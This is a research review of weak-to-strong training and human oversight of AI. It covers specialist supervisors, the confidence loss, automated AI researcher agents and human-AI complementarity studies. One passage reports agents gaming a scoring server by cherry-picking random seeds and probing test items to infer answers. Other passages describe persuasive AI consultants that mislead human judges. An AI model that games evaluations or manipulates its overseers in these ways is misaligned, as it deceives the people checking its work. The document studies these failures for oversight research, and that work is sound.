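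It is hard to decide which specialist should label which image. Majority voting fails when only one of the eight can label an image correctly, and training a model to choose the right specialist would normally require correct labels. Liu and Alahi use the student to choose. They first train it on labels from a single generalist. For each image, they then pick the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current answer, and train the student on that specialist's label. They repeat this with narrower specialists, so that the assignments improve as the student does.

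The chosen label can still differ from the student's answer, because the student needs only approximate knowledge of the subject to find a specialist who knows more. Suppose the student can tell that a photograph shows a dog but guesses the wrong breed. If its guess is enough to pick out the specialist in dogs, that specialist can supply the right breed.

The method also discards doubtful labels in two steps. Liu and Alahi train a local student for each specialist and drop a label unless it is among that student's three most likely categories. They then run a similar check between the local student and the main one.

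When a perfect assigner chose the specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points. The student's own assignments achieved about two thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR on ImageNet was more than 15% better than with a single supervisor. The DomainNet experiment used one specialist for each of the dataset's six image styles, which include sketches, paintings and photographs. PGR improved by 17% when the supervisors gave a single answer and by 14% when they gave probabilities.

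The ImageNet figures for a perfect assigner overstate how much the specialists know. Each specialist chooses among only 125 categories, so assigning an image to the right specialist already rules out 875 wrong answers. When the student does the assigning, that information comes from the student.

### What specialists would need for a reversed gap

Liu and Alahi used specialists because a single supervisor became less useful as the student's advantage over it grew. They made AlexNet supervisors of varying quality by training their classifiers for different lengths of time. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the gap widened. If the same holds for people, an overseer's labels will close the smallest share of the gap in her weakest subjects, and her average across subjects would not show this.

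Choosing between specialists by how closely they agree with the student works only if the student is roughly right. Suppose the housing office has one specialist in home circumstances and another in regulations, and they disagree about a claim. If the student is wrong, it will be closer to the specialist who is also wrong, and the method will use that specialist's label. The office would do better to assign claims to specialists by type, which it can often read from the form.

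The filter would cause more trouble on yes-or-no questions. With 1,000 categories, a label can contradict the student's first choice and still be among its top three. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so a top-three rule would keep every label. A rule that required agreement would keep only the labels the student would have given anyway, and would discard those on the 304 in 4,000 claims where the caseworker was right about home circumstances and the student was wrong.

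Liu and Alahi do not compare each specialist's accuracy with the student's in the specialist's own field, so it is unclear whether any specialist was more accurate than the student there. They also worked only with images, and caution that the results may not carry over to language.

None of these three papers deliberately tests a supervisor that is better than the student at one skill and worse at the others. Such a test would need few new materials. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, the 7-billion-parameter model could label the mathematics questions for a 4-billion-parameter student while the smallest model labelled everything else. Comparing the student's mathematics scores under plain training and under the confidence loss would show whether the loss causes the student to disregard good labels.

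That test would still leave out the private information the caseworker gets from her interviews. To imitate those interviews, the experimenters would have to give the supervisor a document that the student never sees, such as notes on who lives in the flat. They would then have to measure how much of the supervisor's advantage carries over to the student's answers about new applicants.

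## Whether methods tuned on small-model supervisors carry over

Before a weak-to-strong method can help people oversee AI, it has to work with supervisors whose strengths differ from those of the small models it was tuned on, and with new tasks, new data and larger students. Researchers have mostly tested changes of task, data and student. Even when the supervisor is weaker than the student at everything, results from one experiment have often predicted the next poorly.

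### Three tasks and three remedies

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students on small models' labels for language questions, chess puzzles and reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people prefer). A different method helped on each task.

| Task | Share of the gap that plain training recovered | Effect of a larger student | Most helpful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises | Confidence loss |
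| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Share falls | Intermediate model sizes |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the dialogue text |

The confidence loss raised median PGR to nearly 80% on language questions when the gap between supervisor and student was widest, but it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also doesn't transfer easily to chess, because its balancing step is practical only when there are few possible answers, and a chess position usually allows dozens of moves.

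In chess, Burns and colleagues replaced the one large step from supervisor to student with three smaller ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next size up, and so on to the largest. PGR improved, especially for large students. The same procedure brought only small gains on language questions in early tests and none in reward modelling.

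This procedure has a weakness when an unevenly skilled person starts the chain, because only the first student is trained on her labels. If that student fails to learn what the caseworker at the housing office knows about home circumstances, every later student learns from labels that lack that knowledge.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, including the replies people had disliked, without showing it any preferences. This added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Some of the gain may have come from the replies, since people or stronger models had written some of them.

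No method worked in all three settings, and Burns and colleagues leave open why results were so much worse for reward modelling than for language questions. A forecast based on the language results would have been far too optimistic about reward modelling, which matters for oversight because developers use it in training chatbots.

Some results did carry over. Burns and colleagues tuned their training settings for the language tasks on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, and the methods then worked with the largest model and on most of the other datasets. They first saw the benefits of the confidence loss and of intermediate model sizes in quick experiments with linear probes, and both benefits remained in full training. So an experiment that uses little compute can predict the results of one that uses more when the kind of task stays the same.

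In the chess experiments, some students trained by much weaker supervisors also ended up less accurate than the same models without any tuning. PGR doesn't capture this because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the untuned model. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the ceiling is 70%, and the untuned student already solves 50%. If training lowers the student to 45%, PGR is 25/50, or 0.5, even though training made the model less accurate.

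### The open-weight replication

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and a Llama model with 8 billion as the student. The student recovered part of the gap on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative, so the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. These runs used a version of the confidence loss by default.

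The confidence loss's contribution is less clear. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of two standard tests found a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). Coin flips would produce 16 or more wins out of 21 only about 1% of the time. The two standard tests also take the size of each difference into account, so their weaker results imply that the drops on the five datasets where it did worse tended to be larger than the gains on the others. Someone who chose the method for its win count could still get worse results on the task they care about.

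This is consistent with the 2023 result. EleutherAI estimated where its pair would fall on OpenAI's chart and found that the confidence loss made little difference in that part of the chart either. Its other attempts also failed to bring consistent gains. In one, it relabelled the data with the trained student and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. In another, it dropped the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious given the student's activations.

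EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also argues that overseers of superhuman models will need a "validation set", a source of answers more reliable than ordinary human labels, to check whether a model has generalized as they hoped. The housing office needed such a set to find out where its caseworker was reliable.

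### Letting AI agents search for methods

In April 2026, Anthropic announced much larger gains with almost the same supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The supervisor was a chat version of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The student's main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

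Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings. It had no access to the correct labels, but it could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

That score probably overstates how well the winning method works, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test set. Agents tried many random seeds and kept those that happened to score well. They also worked out correct answers by changing the prediction for a single test item and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

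Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. They allowed new training settings but left the methods unchanged.

| Test | Best method | Another leading method |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences (original task) | 0.97 | Not stated separately |
| Checking mathematics answers | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Checking computer code | 0.47 | Worse than the supervisor |

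The best method transferred well to mathematics, and its score on code was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other method failed because it relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. This is a warning for jagged profiles, since a method that relies on the student's own judgement will do poorly in areas where that judgement is poor.

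Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about helpfulness in chat. Performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal from the untrained model, which had to choose between two replies in a single word, and think a richer way of asking might have worked. The method had scored 0.78 on the original task, according to the research post, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale.

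Methods that AI agents discover do not always fail at larger scale. In the follow-up *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents' methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used during the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents were correcting known faults in a model's behaviour, which did not require learning from a weaker supervisor's labels.

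The tests in the April study changed the task, the data or the student, but none deliberately changed what the supervisor was good at. The supervisor's accuracy must have differed between chat, mathematics and code. However, changing the task also changes the student's abilities and the kind of error, so we cannot tell from the results which of these made a method succeed or fail.

### How the discovered methods would treat the caseworker

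The descriptions of the methods give some indication of what might happen with an uneven supervisor. Wen and colleagues explain five of them in detail, and four make different choices about which labels to trust:

| Method | PGR on chat | Labels that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Those that match a signal in the student's activations |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Those that remain likely after weighing the supervisor's reliability against the student's opinion |
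| Overlap density | 0.75 | Those the student's representation can predict and that similar items share |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | Those the supervisor is most confident about, followed by all the others |

Consistency search looks for a direction in the student's activations whose verdict reverses when the two replies swap places. The method gives very little weight to items where this verdict differs from the supervisor's label. On home circumstances, the caseworker's most valuable labels are the ones that correct the student. If the direction's verdicts are wrong in the same places as the student's, the method would discount those labels.

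Overlap density could do more damage. It keeps the half of the data where the labels best fit the student's way of grouping items, so it would tend to drop the caseworker's correct labels on claims that look alike on file but differ in what she heard at an interview. But the wrong labels she gives by using last year's savings limit would score well and stay in, because they follow a simple rule that the student can predict from the file.

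The posterior method is more promising. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong from her confidence, the student's opinion, and how much that opinion changes with the wording of the prompt. It then combines her label with the student's opinion by Bayes' rule. If the student's opinion changes with the wording on claims about home circumstances, the method can favor her label on those claims and still favor the student's opinion on claims about regulations. The method doesn't take the type of claim into account, though adding it would be simple. But it needs informative opinions from the student, and Wen and colleagues blame the failed production trial on a lack of them.

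The curriculum would begin with home circumstances if the caseworker knew her own strengths, but it would not protect against her savings-limit mistake if she were just as sure of her answers about the savings limit.

These are predictions based on the methods' designs, not test results, but the agents had little reason to avoid such failures during the search. When the supervisor is weaker than the student at everything, few of its labels contain anything the student couldn't learn from correct ones, so a method loses little by discarding the supervisor's labels.

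Some of the agents' shortcuts did not use the supervisor's labels at all. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it every time. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts based on patterns in the datasets also succeeded on test data from a different source, so changing the test data would not have exposed them. Repeating the test with a better or worse supervisor would reveal such shortcuts, because the score would stay the same regardless of label quality.

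### Tests with unfamiliar data

Other studies have compared methods when the supervisor labels data unlike the data it learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

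Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and adjusts the weight each one gets while the student trains. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the procedure used no correct labels. They compared RAVEN with seven other methods on image classification, and report gains of 33% to 57% over the best alternative on image, text and preference tasks. Only three of the seven methods suited the preference task, where the student had to generate text, and the confidence loss was not one of them.

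RAVEN might help a housing office choose between good and bad caseworkers, but it gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. If one caseworker is better on home circumstances and another on regulations, a single pair of weights can't favor the better caseworker in both areas. The method also begins by training on items where all the supervisors agree, so if they shared a faulty manual, the student would learn its mistakes early.

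In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) took the supervisor's labels from one dataset and tested the student on others. They compared four methods on three datasets about helpful replies and three about harmless ones, using a Llama pair and a Qwen pair. A method's success on its training dataset was often a poor predictor of its success on the others.

One result with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on the original dataset, but on another dataset the student did 0.39 points worse than its supervisor. PGR can get this high when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. If the ceiling is only 0.1 points above the supervisor, a student that beats the supervisor by 1.5 points has a PGR of 1,500%. A few results like this would decide the ranking if methods were compared by average PGR.

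A method called SEAM had the opposite problem. The student writes reasons based on general principles, and the supervisor then chooses the label. After training on one helpfulness dataset, the Llama student beat its supervisor by 9.95 and 6.25 points on the other two datasets, but was 15.67 points worse on the original. The supervisor had learned the original raters' preferences from correct labels, and the student may have lost that local knowledge by relying on general principles. If so, this resembles what could go wrong with the caseworker, though Le and colleagues did not design the experiment to test it.

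Their own method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal representations move far from where they were before training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But the Qwen student trained on one helpfulness dataset was 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on another.

Testing more pairs of models is useful, but it doesn't replace testing supervisors with different strengths and weaknesses. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined small models into more accurate supervisors and tried them with a range of students. When the supervisors were very small and the students much larger, the better labels didn't improve the students, so a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome. But Goel and colleagues found that different pairs tend to have similarly overlapping errors on the same task, so adding pairs may do little to vary where the supervisor is strong.

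### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would hold the supervisor's overall accuracy fixed, change only its profile, and see whether the same methods came out on top. Suppose there are three skills with equally many yes-or-no questions, and the student's ceiling is 80% on each. Three supervisors could all average 70%:

- **Uniform gap:** 70%, 70% and 70%
- **Uneven gap:** 78%, 72% and 60%
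- **One reversed gap:** 95%, 65% and 50%

We can compare three simplified methods on the items the supervisor has labelled. The first copies every label, the second always keeps the student's own answer, and the third follows the supervisor or the student, whichever is better at each skill. The third method's added complexity lowers its accuracy by one percentage point throughout.

| Method | Uniform gap | Uneven gap | One reversed gap |
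|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the supervisor | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Keep the student's answers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Choose by skill | 79% | 79% | 84% |

Choosing by skill seems needlessly complicated when the supervisor is uniform, so a researcher would sensibly reject it, yet it is the best method by four points when one gap is reversed. Making the supervisor's weaknesses uneven, as the multi-skill study by Zhou and colleagues did, would not be enough to reveal this advantage. An uneven gap could still change the ranking of methods, because real students may copy concentrated errors more readily than scattered ones.

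Flipping correct labels at random would produce exactly the right accuracies, but students correct random errors too easily. Small models trained to different levels on each skill would make more realistic mistakes. For the 95% skill, the labelling model would need a private document in place of the caseworker's interviews. The researchers would also have to keep the type of error similar across the three profiles. Otherwise a method might fail because one supervisor's mistakes were easier to copy, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the failure to the supervisor's profile.

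The methods should include plain training, the confidence loss, a filter, routing by skill, and a control that ignores the supervisor. For each method, the researchers would report accuracy on every skill, for both the labelled items and new ones the student answers alone. They could also check how confident the student is where the supervisor is weak. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that students can be confidently wrong in a supervisor's blind spots, and that overall accuracy is not enough to understand these failures.

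This is feasible with small models. Five methods, three profiles, ten sets of tasks and three random seeds would make 450 training runs. At the scale Wen and colleagues used, each run takes less than two hours, so the total would be under 900 hours if each method needed only one run per combination. Several seeds are needed because a ranking that changes from one seed to the next isn't evidence about the supervisor.

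The closest published design is a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, which kept label accuracy equal and varied the pattern of errors. They report that the success of both plain training and other methods depended critically on the pattern. They call this an initial sensitivity analysis, and they based their patterns on prompt length and the ceiling model's confidence rather than on skills that a person might have. Jeon and colleagues compare more methods, but their use of unfamiliar data lowers the supervisor's accuracy as well as changing where its errors fall. Combining the fixed accuracy of Burns and colleagues with the wider choice of methods in Jeon and colleagues would provide most of the test, and giving the supervisor a private document would add the reversed gap.

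## Studies with human supervisors

People are already better at some things than others, so researchers who study human supervisors don't have to create that unevenness. Studies in which people judge an AI's output can show whether they use what they know or abandon it when the AI disagrees. These studies reveal less about what a student model would learn from the resulting labels, because researchers usually measure only how accurate people's answers are.

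### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial of sandwiching in 2022, using two tasks. One was a set of multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark whose subjects range from high-school to professional level. The other was reading comprehension, with questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer each question, though a story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. On both tasks, they could question a language model that often made mistakes.

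Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

A person working with the model scored about ten points higher than the better of the two alone, on both the exam questions and the questions about stories. Participants seem to have worked out roughly what the model was good at. On exam questions, they learned to trust its memory for facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked it for quotations, which they could check against the text, and found it less useful for questions of interpretation.

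The table leaves out the best performer in each group. Working alone, these two people scored 84% and 89%. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model has. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the people who did much better than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which overseers of a more capable system could not. This probably taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points from the first half of the assisted questions to the second.

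Bowman and colleagues found that help from the model made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, but when the group gave its maximum confidence of 99%, its answers were right only 81% of the time. They report average accuracy for each dataset rather than for each subject, and they did not train a student model on the answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that part of the gain came from people following a simple rule of giving their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. In a reanalysis of the exam data, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which fits this rule. But harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people followed the rule, and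 it doesn't explain the reading results.

If people did follow it, they were using their own confidence to decide when to rely on the model. In that case, the gain came from knowing things the model didn't rather than from catching its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more facts. The caseworker's advantage on home circumstances should last longer, since it comes from her interviews.

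### How the result depends on who is stronger

A ten-point gain over the better of the human or the AI alone is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores.

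Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second result combines two opposite effects. Pairs beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

One set of experiments shows the contrast well because the tasks shared the same design and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on each. The last column below gives the calculated rate at which at least one party would be right if their errors were independent.

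| Task | People | AI | Pair | Either party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Both the bird task and the fake-review task left room for improvement, but the human-AI pair improved only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling the AI. In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so misjudging when to trust it could make the result worse.

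These are averages for whole tasks, so they don't directly show what happens when one person is strong on some items and weak on others. If the same pattern held within a single job, a caseworker who reviewed every AI decision would improve the ones about home circumstances and spoil some of those about regulations. Dividing the work in advance would then be better. Only three of the experiments did this. Their average gain over the better party was 0.22, but with so few experiments, that could easily be due to chance.

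Most of that research predates current chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. In those, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outliers, so the problem has evidently persisted with more capable AI.

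In the newer analysis, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, which supports dividing it by strength. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they tested many such factors and because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Like the earlier analysis, this one compares averages and does not examine training a student.

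### Sending people the items the AI doubts

Routing avoids some of the damage by keeping the AI's answers when it is confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People and an AI rater judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot.

The AI rater searched the web and produced up to 50 usable verdicts per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched that answer. If confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority vote replaced the AI's answer.

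| | All sentences | The 280 sentences the AI doubted |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routing, with people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but 11 points more accurate on the 15% of sentences that the AI was unsure about. The gap therefore reversed in real human judgements, and the AI's confidence was enough to identify where. Routing added 1.6 points, which is the 11-point difference multiplied by 15%.

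Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold partly because it gave the best results on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. But a range of thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone. The study covers one kind of task, breaks down results by the AI's confidence, and did not train a student on the combined labels.

Routing has helped much less on more varied tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone, although perfect routing would have added 8.9.

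The follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Tasks included recognising unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception and checking facts. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, against 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. Only the human answer was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet's on 15.5%, so always choosing the better answer would have reached 78.0%.

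These people were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, whereas the small-model supervisors that Goel and colleagues tested were right on about 21% of the items that the ceiling model got wrong. The comparison is rough, because the ceiling model had trained on each task and Sonnet had not, and because guessing succeeds more often on some kinds of question than on others. Within the study, people's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). A human second opinion was therefore potentially more useful than one from another AI.

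The routing methods did not realise that potential. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better party. Some combinations improved accuracy, but others reduced it by as much or more.

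The confidence measures were too weak. We can test a measure by how often it gives a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Sonnet's stated confidence did so 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the three human raters did so only 64% of the time, so people can agree with one another in areas where they are unreliable.

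The study reports results by domain as well as by item, but the confidence-based rules were fitted to all the training datasets together, so they could not, for instance, give people's answers more weight on deception. Another router took the content of each question into account, using patterns of human advantage from the earlier study. It preserved more of the people's corrections but also overruled more of the AI's correct answers. Knowing where people tend to be better is evidently not enough if the tendency is weak or doesn't carry over to new tasks. This study, too, did not train a student on the combined answers.

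### Assistance can remove the useful disagreements

People who struggle to judge an item can be shown some of the AI's work. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of doing this against giving no help, using sentences the AI doubted. Showing only search results and selected quotations worked best. This raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64% with the evidence and 62% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

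When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% in cases where the AI was right. But they also accepted more of its mistakes, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Presenting an AI argument for each verdict avoided this over-reliance but didn't help people when the AI was right.

By a later round, people had gained experience, and unassisted individuals had improved from 75% to 83% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped people on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. Routing to unassisted people still beat the AI, at 90.3%. So a human supervisor's profile can change during a project, and a rule for using her labels may need updating even if the AI stays the same.

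*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found larger losses with two other kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Average human accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. Separating the items by whether the AI was right on its own shows why:

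| Type of help | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | Accuracy rose by 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | Accuracy rose by 11.5 points |

With Sonnet's help, the share of all items on which people could correct the AI fell from 12.7% to about 7%, a loss of over 40% of the corrections that make a human supervisor useful. Average accuracy changed little, so it doesn't show this loss.

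The losses affected safety judgements too. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans when working alone, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. Offering alternatives also did little to stop people accepting wrong answers. On a lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was correct, just 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the correct one, although the display did not reveal Sonnet's ranking.

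Some of these differences may have other causes. The researchers describe their comparisons as observational, and they tested each kind of help with a different model. On two datasets, the AI they scored could search the web, but the assistant could not. The fall in corrections is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which they expected participants to know little about. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and its first answer was right on 75% of the questions.

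In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the chatbot's first answer every time. Their sense of what they knew was a limited guide, since before the conversation they were right on only 60% of the questions where they felt they were doing more than guessing.

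Each person saw one question that the chatbot had got wrong. They answered 72 of these 192 questions (38%) correctly. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions the chatbot got right. They added nine percentage points to the chatbot's 75% by correcting its errors, but lost thirteen by rejecting its correct answers.

In 20 of the 72 corrections, the chatbot itself switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

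Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, these participants did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that reading both sides may help people correct some of its errors. Offering a bonus for good questioning strategies had no significant effect.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, which was not a significant difference. Experts had judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions likely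 to help, so this was not a strong test of guided research.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer often includes several true statements, and people may have gained confidence in the conclusion each time they verified one of them.

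Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. If their errors had been independent of GPT-4's, either the person or GPT-4 would have been right on 93% of the questions. Their errors must have overlapped somewhat, since some questions are harder for everyone. Still, the people who did their own research and also saw GPT-4's answer did no better than those who only did research.

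The ten's scores also varied much more than the others'. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps reading the AI's answer first helps weak judges but hinders strong ones. This is only a possibility, because the group was tiny and was not part of the randomised comparison, but it would be a serious problem for oversight by specialists.

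In their main results, Recchia and colleagues split accuracy by whether the AI was right, not by subject. Medical and legal experience did not significantly predict performance, but they tested this across all 48 questions, and averaging over that many could easily hide a surgeon's advantage on the surgery questions.

They also came closer to training a student on human work than the other studies did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best researchers had investigated questions, then had it generate similar investigations for 362 new questions. With these investigations in its prompt, GPT-4o did no better than when it answered directly. Two people and 72 examples may be too few to teach a skill. The records also contained the results of real web searches, whereas the fine-tuned model had to make up its results, so it could imitate the form of an investigation without finding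 the facts.

### Labels given after talking to an AI

A persuasive AI could make these problems worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which an AI consultant argued for a single answer. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. A more capable assistant can therefore lead to worse labels if it argues for wrong answers as skilfully as for right ones.

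Suppose the caseworker discusses each home-circumstances claim with the AI before labelling it. On her own she is right about 95% of them. If she lost corrections at the same rate as the people who saw Sonnet's suggestions, and the AI fixed the same proportion of her mistakes as of theirs, her accuracy would fall to about 88%. This may be too pessimistic for someone who has interviewed the applicant. But she would lose accuracy on the claims where the office most needs her judgement, and the labels would still look like human labels.

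Discussion also makes the caseworker's errors overlap more with the AI's, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A student model trained on the resulting labels could learn the AI's mistakes as if a person had confirmed them.

As a precaution, the office could ask for her answer before showing her the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* proposes testing this, and Recchia and colleagues already collected answers both before and after people saw the AI's. The office could keep both of her answers as labels and use audited claims to find out which is more reliable for each type of claim. It might prefer her first answer for claims about home circumstances and her second for claims about regulations.

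### Combining stronger oversight with weak-to-strong training

Helping people give better labels and helping a student learn from bad ones are two responses to the same problem. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, Ansh argues that researchers should treat them as a single research direction, combine them freely, and compare each with the other. In one proposed combination, a person chooses between two answers after the AI has criticised both, and says how confident she is. The student then trains only on her confident choices, or on all her choices with a loss that encourages the student to be confident.

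The post also explains why researchers have usually studied the approaches separately. Assisted oversight needs a weaker model that can at least follow instructions, whereas weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the supervisor is far behind the student. When Ansh wrote, models were only just capable enough for assisted oversight, so no pair met both requirements, and Ansh thought the two approaches still needed somewhat different settings. The smallest supervisor in the OpenAI experiments, for example, was trained with about as much computing power as GPT-2, far too little for assisted oversight.

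That obstacle has probably become smaller, since the supervisor in Anthropic's 2026 experiment was a chat model with only half a billion parameters. But following a chat format is much easier than making good use of an AI's criticism. People can use that criticism well while being far behind the AI at part of the task, so an experiment with human supervisors could meet both requirements without waiting for better small models.

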